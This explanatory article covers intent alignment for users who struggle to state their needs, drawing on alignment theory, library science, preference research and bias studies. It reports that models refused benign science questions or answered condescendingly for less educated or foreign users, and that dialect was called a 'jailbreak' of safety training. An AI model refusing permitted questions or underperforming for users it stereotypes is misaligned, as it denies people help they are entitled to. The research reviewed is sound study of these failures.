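# Intent alignment for users who cannot clearly articulate what they want

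## What it means to serve a user who cannot say what they want

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. The idea comes from research on the safety of very capable AI, but it applies equally to the chatbots people now ask about rashes, rent and homework. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, and they take requests in ordinary language. That suits people who write easily, know the subject and have decided what they want, but many users lack at least one of these advantages.

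A person with a sudden, severe headache might type only "my head hurts, what should I do". A chatbot could sensibly suggest water, rest and paracetamol. *Headaches*, from Britain's NHS, gives the same advice for an ordinary headache, but it also tells people to call an ambulance or go to hospital if the headache started suddenly and is extremely painful, or if it comes with confusion, a stiff neck or a head injury in the past three months. The chatbot's reply would be dangerous for this person, who didn't mention that the headache was sudden and severe. Even fuller messages do not guarantee a safe answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

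### Trying and succeeding

AI researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because they believe H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant has failed but is still aligned, because they were trying to do what H wanted.

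By this standard, the chatbot that recommended paracetamol may be fully aligned, since it may have been trying to help with too little information. But under the definition, an aligned system also tries to find out what H wants in the way H would want it to. It should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. In the headache case, the stakes are very high, the message contains little information, and a question takes the person a few seconds to answer. An aligned and competent assistant would ask how the headache started, or at least name the danger signs in its answer.

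If the system does neither, it may have misjudged the situation, which is a failure of ability. Or its training may have pushed it towards answers that look complete, whether or not they help, which is closer to a failure of motive. An observer who sees only the reply cannot tell which happened. Experiments with chatbots mostly measure whether people ended up with what they needed, so a bad result is strong evidence that the system served them badly but weak evidence about what it was trying to do.

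Christiano also acknowledges that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H at all, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. He has a very weak assistant in mind, but a model that writes fluently for one user and can barely follow another's dialect comes close to this case for the second user only. A single verdict on whether the model is aligned may therefore hide large differences between users.

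### Aligned with what?

"What H wants" is the harder half of the definition, as Christiano says. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several things the phrase could mean. These often coincide for a user who writes clearly and knows the facts, but they differ in the case of the headache message.

An assistant aligned with *instructions* does what the person literally tells it to do. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. The problem with the headache message is less dramatic. It specifies so little that almost any remark about headaches would satisfy it.

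*Intentions* are what the person means by the words. This person wants to know what to do about this particular headache, and surely also whether it is dangerous. A good reader can infer that much from seven words. Gabriel treats the gap between instruction and intention largely as a matter of understanding language, culture and implied meaning. But when a request is poorly expressed, the gap also includes missing facts, such as when the pain began, that interpretation cannot supply.

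An assistant could instead serve a person's *revealed preferences*, the wants inferred from their behaviour, but Gabriel objects to this approach. If the person had asked about headaches before, and each time took a painkiller and closed the chat, the assistant would suggest a painkiller again. Gabriel argues that behaviour is informative only about choices people have actually faced, which makes it a poor guide to emergencies, and that many different sets of wants can explain the same behaviour. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities scale down what they hope for. Someone who has never been able to afford a doctor may ask for a home remedy and sincerely want nothing more.

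*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. For example, almost anyone who knew what a sudden, extreme headache can mean would want to be told to call an ambulance. To serve these preferences, the assistant has to correct the wishes it observes, and so must act on a wish the person does not yet have. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person may still have harmful aims.

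*Interests* are what is objectively best for the person. Here they include survival and health, and they support the same action as the person's informed preferences. The two would differ if the person learned of the danger and still refused to go, perhaps for fear of the bill. An assistant that served interests would then keep urging the person to go, while one that served informed preferences would, at some point, help them stay at home as safely as possible.

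Gabriel himself proposes aligning AI with values, by which he means principles that combine these elements and also protect other people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. For one person with one headache, that dispute matters less than the choice among the other targets, and informed preferences seem the best reading of "what H wants". On that reading, the paracetamol reply is a mistake because it doesn't serve the preferences H would have if informed, but the assistant still may not overrule a person who understands the risk. The difficulty is inferring those preferences from the message.

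### Why the words fall short

A user faces an *expression barrier* when they know what they want but cannot put it into words that the system handles well. For example, a woman who moved to Denmark last year knows that her headache came on within a second, but she can only say "head" and "hurts" in Danish, and the assistant works poorly in her own language.

A user faces a *knowledge barrier* when they do not know the subject well enough to tell which facts or choices matter. A man who fell off a ladder six weeks ago could write a fluent page about his headache and never mention the fall, because he does not know the two could be related.

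A user has an *unformed preference* when they have not yet decided what they want, so they cannot fully report it. For example, a tenant might ask for help with a letter about damp without having decided whether to seek repairs, a lower rent or a way out of the lease. Careful questions from an assistant may help the tenant decide, but their wording can also influence the decision.

One person can face all three obstacles. The woman in Denmark may also be unaware that the speed of onset matters, and may not have decided whether she would leave two sleeping children to go to hospital. The obstacles are still worth distinguishing because they call for different help. Asking "Is there anything else you can tell me?" may help her express herself if she can answer in her own language or by pointing to a picture. It won't help the man with the ladder, who would truthfully say no. He needs the assistant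 to bring up head injuries itself. The tenant needs to see the options side by side.

The causes also affect different items on Gabriel's list. An expression barrier makes a user's instructions differ from their intentions. A knowledge barrier leaves the intention intact, but the intention differs from the user's informed preference. An unformed preference is more awkward because the intention itself is incomplete. Gabriel touches on this in a footnote, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial plans, which people fill in as they go.

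*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) draws a related division from the study of interfaces. It argues that people who write to a language model may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect from its output. The first problem resembles an unformed preference, and the second resembles an expression barrier. The third is ignorance about the model, whereas the man with the ladder is ignorant about headaches, so the two schemes only partly overlap. The paper bases its theory on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and does not measure how often each problem occurs.

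The problem is sharper with chatbots than with older software. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that designers have usually taken the user's intention as given and concentrated on helping the user carry it out. A word processor has a button for bold type, and nobody needs to know why the user wants bold. A chatbot offers an empty box that accepts anything. A paper form at a clinic would have a line for "when did the pain start?", but someone describing the pain to a chatbot must think to mention this unaided.

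Their main example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". A usable version would mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the speech should last about five minutes and contain some humour, and that it should wish Taylor well on the golf course. The request is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out information the assistant needs to choose between different good answers. Yet its writer may know these details and be able to type them, but not have foreseen that the model would need them. A short request therefore doesn't prove that the user faces a barrier, because a hurried expert, the woman in Denmark and the man with the ladder can all send the same one.

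### How many people this concerns

No official statistic measures how many people cannot put a request into words. Literacy figures come closest, and they vary widely depending on the skill level required to count as literate.

UNESCO, the UN's education agency, sets a low bar for literacy. It counts people aged 15 and over as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. On that measure, 88% of the world's adults were literate in 2024, up from 86% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In sub-Saharan Africa the rate was 69%. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's department for economic and social affairs, reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Even people counted as literate may struggle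 with a chatbot. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) points out that the measure does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or read health instructions.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. Andreas Schleicher, its director for education and skills, puts the number tested at 160,000. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average across the participating OECD countries, 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, the two lowest of six bands. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. About 17% were at Level 1, where people can find information on a single page if the question points to it fairly plainly. The other 9% were below Level 1 and could manage simple sentences and very short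 passages.

These levels matter for reading the answer as much as for making the request. The NHS page sorts headaches into four degrees of urgency, with a list of conditions under most of them. If a chatbot reproduced the page faithfully, the reader would have to check several criteria at once, which the OECD describes as a Level 2 skill. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* reports that most adults with low skills understand basic sentences but still find reading an effort. A person who managed to make the request and received a correct, complete reply might still miss the line about calling an ambulance.

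A low score does not always mean little schooling. The survey offered a short "doorstep" interview in 43 languages to adults who could not take part because of language. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 91% of those who took it were born abroad and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school. They made up only 1.7% of respondents, but they clearly illustrate the expression barrier, because many of them presumably know what they want and could say it in another language.

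These figures are all imperfect proxies. The OECD's literacy test measures reading, not writing, so it cannot show how many people would struggle to compose a message. The other two causes also affect people who read and write well, and the man with the ladder may be one of them.

### How assistants learn to follow requests

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Given the headache message, it might write the rest of an anxious forum post. Developers turn it into an assistant in further steps, including instruction training. They give it many example requests, each with a good answer, and adjust it until it responds to new requests in the same way.

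The next stage is *preference learning*, training on people's judgements of which answers are better. A *rater* reads a request with two or more answers and marks the best. People cannot judge every answer produced during training, so developers use the raters' choices to train a separate *reward model*, which scores an answer by predicting how a rater would judge it. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed this kind of arrangement as a way to build systems that act on their users' intentions. In their scheme the feedback comes from the user, whereas for commercial chatbots much of it comes from paid raters. Some developers have another language model judge the answers, or train the assistant directly on the comparisons without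 a reward model.

Using a rater in place of the user matters little when the request is complete. When the request is only seven words about a headache, the rater knows no more than the assistant about what the user is feeling. Suppose one reply lists remedies and the other only asks how the pain began. A rater who judges each reply on its own may well prefer the list because it looks more helpful, and the reward model will then learn to score questions low. The same method could avoid this, since raters who knew the whole case, or who judged the conversation by how it ended, could reward the question instead.

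Better instructions to raters would not settle whose preferences the model should learn. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that efforts to align language models rely heavily on human preferences, which may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. That warning concerns people's preferences about their own lives, whereas a rater is guessing at someone else's. If few raters write or live as the user does, the reward model has little relevant data for scoring answers to that user.

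## Theories of how unstated needs are drawn out

An assistant that cannot tell from a request what the user wants can ask questions, offer examples or watch what the user does. These are forms of *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a person wants. Librarians, psychologists and decision theorists studied elicitation long before chatbots existed, and they disagree about how much of what a person wants already exists in their mind before elicitation begins.

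### The question at the library desk

The librarian Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), described four levels through which a need becomes a question. The *visceral need* is the actual need before the person has words for it, which may feel like only a vague dissatisfaction. The *conscious need* is a mental description of the need, probably rambling and ambiguous. The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question. The *compromised need* is the question the person presents, recast to fit what they expect the library to have.

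A chatbot usually receives the compromised need. The tenant with the damp flat might start with a feeling that the place is making everyone ill, have muddled thoughts about mould, rent and the lease, and then form the question "What can I get my landlord to do?" But the tenant has heard that chatbots are good at letters, so they type "write a letter to my landlord about damp". The chatbot writes the letter without addressing the tenant's question.

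Taylor thought that a skilled librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one, before searching. The librarians he interviewed tried to learn the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the question fits the way the library organises its files, and what kind of answer the person will accept. He thought the purpose was probably the most important, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. One person asked for the magazine *Aviation Week*, and the request grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for material on rat repellents.

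Taylor's evidence came from taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each, and he said that no quantitative data existed. He interviewed only specialist librarians, whose visitors were highly motivated and had some idea of what would count as an answer. If even these people asked for the wrong thing, poor literacy cannot be the whole explanation. The librarians' technique may be harder to transfer, though, because they often knew their visitors personally and relied on conversation. One told Taylor that getting people to write the question down was no help at all, because writing gives no feedback.

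In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) used a similar observation to criticize search systems. They argued that people look for information because they have noticed that they don't know enough to solve some problem. Belkin and his colleagues called this condition an *anomalous state of knowledge*. People in this state usually cannot specify what would resolve it, because that is the knowledge they lack.

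Most search systems of the time looked for the text that best matched the request. That works if the request resembles the answer, but users are asking about something they don't know, and documents are written by people who do know it. The man who fell off a ladder didn't mention the fall in his request, so the best match for his words would be a page about ordinary headaches rather than one about head injuries, which would mention falls. A language model does more than match words, but an assistant that answers every request as written also relies on the user having mentioned everything important.

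Belkin and colleagues proposed that people describe their problem and the system work out what information they need. In a design study, they interviewed people about their problems and used a program to map which words occurred close together in the statements. From the maps, they judged intuitively that only two of 35 people had needs suited to best-match searching. The study tested whether such a system was feasible, but not whether it found better documents.

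Describing the problem may still not be enough for the man with the ladder, because he would not mention the fall unless the system asked about it.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

Both library theories assume that a need exists before anyone asks about it, even if it changes later. Some psychologists doubt that people always have a settled preference beforehand. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different answers. He concludes that people often form a preference while answering. Such a preference is called a *constructed preference*.

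Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. When people chose between them, the bets were about equally popular. The same people later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the sums of money when naming a price and on the chances of winning when choosing.

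The pattern also appears outside gambling. In a study of road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme. Similarly, the tenant might choose repairs over a rent cut, but then name a smaller cut when an assistant asks how large a cut would be worth as much as the repairs.

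The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested 13 possible objections to these preference reversals, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them by having people trade repeatedly in a market with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience can therefore make preferences more consistent, but few tenants get repeated practice at leaving a lease. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Someone who has eaten many apples and oranges can presumably say which they prefer.

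How much researchers read into people's answers also depends on their training. Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) observes that survey researchers, economists and decision researchers make different assumptions about the values people have to report, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers. It opens with two real survey questions, one about how happy people are these days and one about what they would have paid to be rid of a single bout of tiredness in the past month, which few people had probably considered before.

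When people don't know what they want, asking them questions can distort their answers. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) describes three ways this can happen. Questions can confuse people, which adds random error, hint at a correct response, which pushes everyone in the same direction, or make opinions seem clearer and more coherent than they are. For example, an assistant that asked a tenant to rate "leaving the flat" from one to ten would get a number even if leaving was only a passing thought, and might then treat that thought as a plan.

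*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, a later chapter by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), argues that people still have basic values to go on, and that they build specific preferences out of these using whatever cues they can find. The tenant may have no view on leases but care a great deal about a child's cough and a short walk to school. An assistant could start with those concerns and work towards the options.

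Medical research suggests that finding out what people value by asking them is harder than it sounds. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, asked how much various things would matter to them at the end of life. The median rating was ten out of ten for both living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible, although the two often conflict. Some ratings had very little connection with the treatment patients said they would want. Asking about values one at a time evidently does not make people weigh them against each other.

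More thinking time may not help either. In the randomised trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The two groups expressed similar preferences about life support in four scenarios. These preferences may have been more settled than Slovic's account suggests. But comparing groups cannot show whether individual patients would have changed their minds, and encouraging people to deliberate is a weaker intervention than posing the choice differently.

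Constructed preferences also complicate the idea of serving what users would want if they knew the facts. For a sudden, extreme headache, almost any honest explanation of the facts leads to the same wish. For the tenant, a fair explanation that begins with legal rights could produce a different wish from an equally fair one that begins with the cost of moving, so there may be no single informed preference for the assistant to discover. Slovic describes how the philosopher Douglas MacLean had a similar worry about doctors, who help form the preferences of the patients whose consent they seek. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept the role of helping to form preferences. They compare the person asking to an architect who helps construct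 a defensible view, not an archaeologist who digs one up. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same doubts apply to the people who rate model answers.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory sets aside where preferences come from and asks whether a question is worth asking. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, who use the idea to train an assistant, write it in a form equivalent to this:

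$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid a,o]\right]-\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is what the assistant does, and *U* is how good that action is for the user. The last term is the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now, and the term before it is the best result it can expect once it has an answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

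Suppose a farmer asks why her maize is sick. From her message, the assistant puts the probability of a pest at 0.6 and of a nutrient shortage at 0.4. The right treatment is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If the assistant asks nothing, it should recommend the pest treatment, which has an expected value of 6. If it asks her which problem it is and she is always right, the expected value rises to 10, so the question is worth 4.

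Now suppose she is right only 70% of the time, whichever problem she has. Of 100 such farmers, 60 have pests and 42 of them say so, while 40 have a nutrient shortage and 28 of them say so. An assistant that follows their answers treats 70 fields correctly, so the expected value is 7 and the question is worth 1. If the farmers are right only 60% of the time, the assistant treats 36 plus 24, or 60, fields correctly. The question is then worth nothing, because the assistant would do just as well without asking.

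The same question can thus be worth asking one farmer but not another. It can also do harm if the assistant misjudges how accurate the farmer's answer is likely to be. If she is guessing, and so is right half the time, an assistant that trusts her will average 5, which is worse than not asking. An assistant that adjusts its estimate of accuracy when a user is unsure avoids this loss, but one that has learned from confident, well-informed users may not.

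A different question may also help. The farmer might not know what is wrong with the plants but could say with certainty whether the leaves have holes. If that sign pointed to the right cause 90% of the time, asking about it would be worth 3. The farmer only has to report what she can see, because the assistant knows what the holes mean.

As written, the calculation leaves out the user's time and annoyance, so a question worth 1 is a bad one if the burden of answering it is greater than 1. It also counts only the immediate benefit of each answer, although some questions are useful mainly because their answers make better questions possible. Finally, someone has to supply the values. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the table matters more if the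 picture is for a furniture catalogue. To know which question is worth more, the assistant needs some idea of the picture's purpose, which is what Taylor's librarians asked about.

The formula also treats the user's preferences as fixed. If asking the tenant about moving out makes moving out more attractive, *U* differs before and after the question, and the subtraction no longer measures an improvement.

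### Learning the goal from what people do

Users also reveal what they want through their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person's behaviour and infers which goals would explain it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using this method to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for that person. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. It would be better for the person to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to ask what the steam button does.

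Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers call an *assistance game*. At the start, the human knows θ, a set of numbers that describes what they value. The robot knows only which values of θ are possible and how likely each one is. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. They share a single score that depends on θ, so the robot can do well only by serving the human. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

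In one example, a human first makes two office items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that took this as natural behaviour would overestimate the human's liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human does better by acting slightly against their own preference so that the robot can infer their values more accurately.

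Optimal teaching is a lot to expect of a user. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from people, points out that ordinary demonstrations could be easier, because an optimal teacher also has to consider how the robot learns. People who have trouble with chatbots are presumably less likely than experts to know how the system will interpret them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the requirement that the human acts rationally, and their method can solve larger games. However, it requires the human to know the reward parameters θ in full, and the skilled human teacher in their solutions is a computed strategy rather than a real person.

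In the game, the robot doesn't know the human's goal, but both players can see the state of the world. The case of the man with the ladder is almost the opposite, because his goal is obvious but the assistant is missing a fact. If the assistant read his message as a well-planned lesson, it would take his silence about a fall to mean that no fall worth mentioning had happened.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know what they value. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards and learns about each by trying it. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the human sees the reward. The robot must use the suggestions to infer what the human is learning about the rewards.

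If a person already knows the best option and picks it more often than any other, an assistant can copy their most frequent choice, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the interaction lasts. When the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. For example, a woman who knows how useful she finds written explanations might try one voice message, get a bad one, and ask for text from then on. An assistant that copies her most frequent request sends text every time, so neither of them discovers that most voice messages would have suited her better.

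Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the human most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. The robot follows the human's most common suggestion but sometimes tries each of the other options, less often over time. The woman would get an occasional voice message without asking for it. In simulations, robots that allowed for the human's learning tended to explore on the human's behalf, then observe the human's choices, then settle on the best option.

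More surprisingly, a robot can learn what is good from people who choose poorly for themselves. Suppose someone repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. Alone, they keep returning to bad options forever. But if they make suggestions to a robot, it can infer from each one exactly whether the last result was good or bad. With the right robot, the pair can therefore do as well as the best possible player acting alone. This is encouraging for users who struggle with words, because an assistant may learn more from a plain "again" or "something else" than from a careful request. The proof applies to rewards that are simply good or bad, and to choices that come up many times, such as how to format a message, rather than choices an assistant can't try out, such as which lease to sign.

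### What each theory assumes about the user

| Theory | What it assumes about the user | Cause it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels of need | Has a real need and can discuss its purpose | Mainly the expression barrier |
| Anomalous state of knowledge | Has noticed a gap and can describe the problem behind it | The knowledge barrier, if the description includes the facts that matter |
| Constructed preferences | Has basic values but no ready preference among unfamiliar options | Unformed preferences |
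| Value of information | Has fixed preferences and answers with an accuracy the assistant can estimate | The expression and knowledge barriers, which both lower accuracy |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Knows their goal and can act so as to teach it | The expression barrier, where actions can replace words |
| Assistive bandit | Has fixed preferences but discovers them by trying things | Unformed preferences, where choices repeat |

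The differences matter in practice when a user replies "I don't know". The woman in Denmark may lack only the Danish words, and the farmer may be able to describe her maize's leaves even if she can't diagnose the problem. The tenant may really not know, in which case asking again more precisely could produce an answer that doesn't reflect any view the tenant holds.

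## Tests that change how a request is worded or who seems to be asking

Suppose the woman in Denmark and a native speaker send an assistant the same facts about a headache, and she gets worse advice. The assistant may have understood less of her message, or it may have understood it fully and answered differently because of who she seemed to be. Improving the model's Danish would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

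Researchers try to tell these apart by asking the same question with different wording or context. Some add a statement about the person asking. This removes no facts relevant to the answer, so if the answer gets worse, stereotyping is a likely cause. Others rewrite the message with misspellings, hesitant phrases or a smaller vocabulary, which mainly tests whether meaning gets lost. The two tests overlap because writing style also gives clues about who is writing.

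### Telling the model who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin, and each model also answered without a biography for comparison. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B) date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

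On TruthfulQA, all three models scored lower for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they did with no biography. To isolate education, the researchers also wrote matched biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
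| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, little education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's score hardly changed. Claude lost about four points for the American with little education and 26 for the Iranian with little education. The two traits together lowered its score far more than either did alone. Llama 3 lost at least 11 points with every biography, and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Stereotyping does not explain that well. Llama 3 is a small model, and any extra text before the question may have distracted it.

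Another experiment varied the user's country, using anonymised biographies of real doctoral students. Claude scored 91% to 93% on SciQ for the Iranian students, against 95.6% with no biography, but its score did not drop for the Chinese students. With biographies of less educated people from the same countries, GPT-4's SciQ score fell by 2 to 3 points, Llama 3's by 12 to 15, and Claude's by between 3 points for an American man and 16 for an Iranian man.

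Claude also declined to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3% to 4% for every other group. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users slightly less often than users with no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. Even for foreign users with little education, whom Claude refused most, that share would amount to about one in twenty of all responses.

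These refusals bear on intent alignment more directly than most test results do, because a lack of knowledge can't explain them. One question asked which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. Without a user biography, Claude correctly named nuclear bombs. When given the biography of a less educated Russian, it said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may encourage models to withhold information from people they might mislead.

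Some of the replies seem to have a more mundane cause, which is that the model treated the user's biography as a part to play. When the same Russian villager asked about investing, Claude answered as if it were the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." This may have happened because the prompt ran straight from a self-introduction into a question. The user still gets no answer, but this is a different fault from deciding that he couldn't handle one.

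People rarely describe themselves before asking a chatbot about bombs, and the closest everyday equivalent is a memory feature like ChatGPT's, which stores details about a user and brings them into later conversations. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026, so its figures apply to three older systems.

People reveal their background more often through the way they write than by stating it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, small *open-weight* models that anyone can download and run. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user declared an identity, for example by saying that he was a Black man and a sales executive. In others the user wrote the instruction in African American English or Singapore's colloquial English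 and mentioned no identity. A control prompt gave the bare instruction in standard English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete a sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were refusals on policy grounds. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The declared Black user received 630 evasions, and the declared white and Singaporean users received 848 between them. Prompts that declared no identity drew far fewer, with 116 for African American English, 95 for the control prompts in plain standard English, and 16 for Singapore English. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's safety training. The Singapore English result fits that description better than the African American English result, which was slightly higher than the control.

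Their dialect prompts test style as a sign of identity and provide little evidence about lost meaning. Only the instruction was in dialect, while the sentence to be completed stayed in standard English. The researchers drafted the dialect lines with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guides, but did not recruit native speakers, so results may differ for real speakers.

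The way they counted refusals also matters for anyone who cannot explain what they want. Asking for the rest of the prompt is a failure when the task is to finish a sentence, but asking for more is probably the best response to a seven-word prompt about a headache. A test that counted such requests as refusals would penalize the assistant for them.

### What poor wording costs

To study lost meaning, researchers have to change the request itself. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. They had a language model translate these into English at controlled levels of skill. The result is FABLE, a set of 190,911 English versions. The levels come from a rubric for grading second-language writing, which scores five dimensions from 1 to 4:

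- *Content* is how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- *Organization* is whether they come in a sensible order and connect.
- *Vocabulary* is the range and choice of words.
- *Language use* is grammar and sentence construction.
- *Mechanics* is spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting.

The weakest version of a request for help with an email about Chinese food begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In the strongest version, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

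Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models. The answers reproduced few of the spelling and grammar mistakes in the requests. However, in a further analysis of three models, requests with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways.

The study does not test why the results differ. A plausible explanation is that models learn from text that is mostly spelled correctly, so they write "wants" whatever the user typed, and a misspelt word usually still shows which word the user meant. But if a vague request never mentions that the email is for classmates, the model can only guess who will read it. Models also tend to match a user's style, which could explain the more limited vocabulary.

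Another language model scored the quality of the answers on a five-point scale. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher when the request was one level better in a single dimension. Even going from the bottom level to the top in one dimension would add only 0.12 to 0.42 points. Zhou and colleagues left organization out of this calculation because its scores overlapped too much with those of the other dimensions.

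That is a small effect, but people who write poorly in a second language are often weak in several dimensions. If the effects add up, as the regression assumes, going from the lowest level to the highest in all four dimensions would add roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, so bad spelling in a request can make the answer less useful even when the answer has no spelling mistakes.

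Some of this loss comes from missing information rather than wording. For the lowest level of content, the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient, which can remove information from the request. The judging model then compared each answer with an accurate translation of the original, so an answer could follow the degraded request and still lose marks. That is a fair standard for intent alignment, since the original is the best record of what the user intended, but it doesn't separate misreading what the user wrote from not knowing what the user left out. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which suggests that the loss of information was usually modest.

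The scores are also rough. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of human annotators. A language model imitating someone who writes English poorly may not make the mistakes that real people make, especially people whose first language isn't Chinese.

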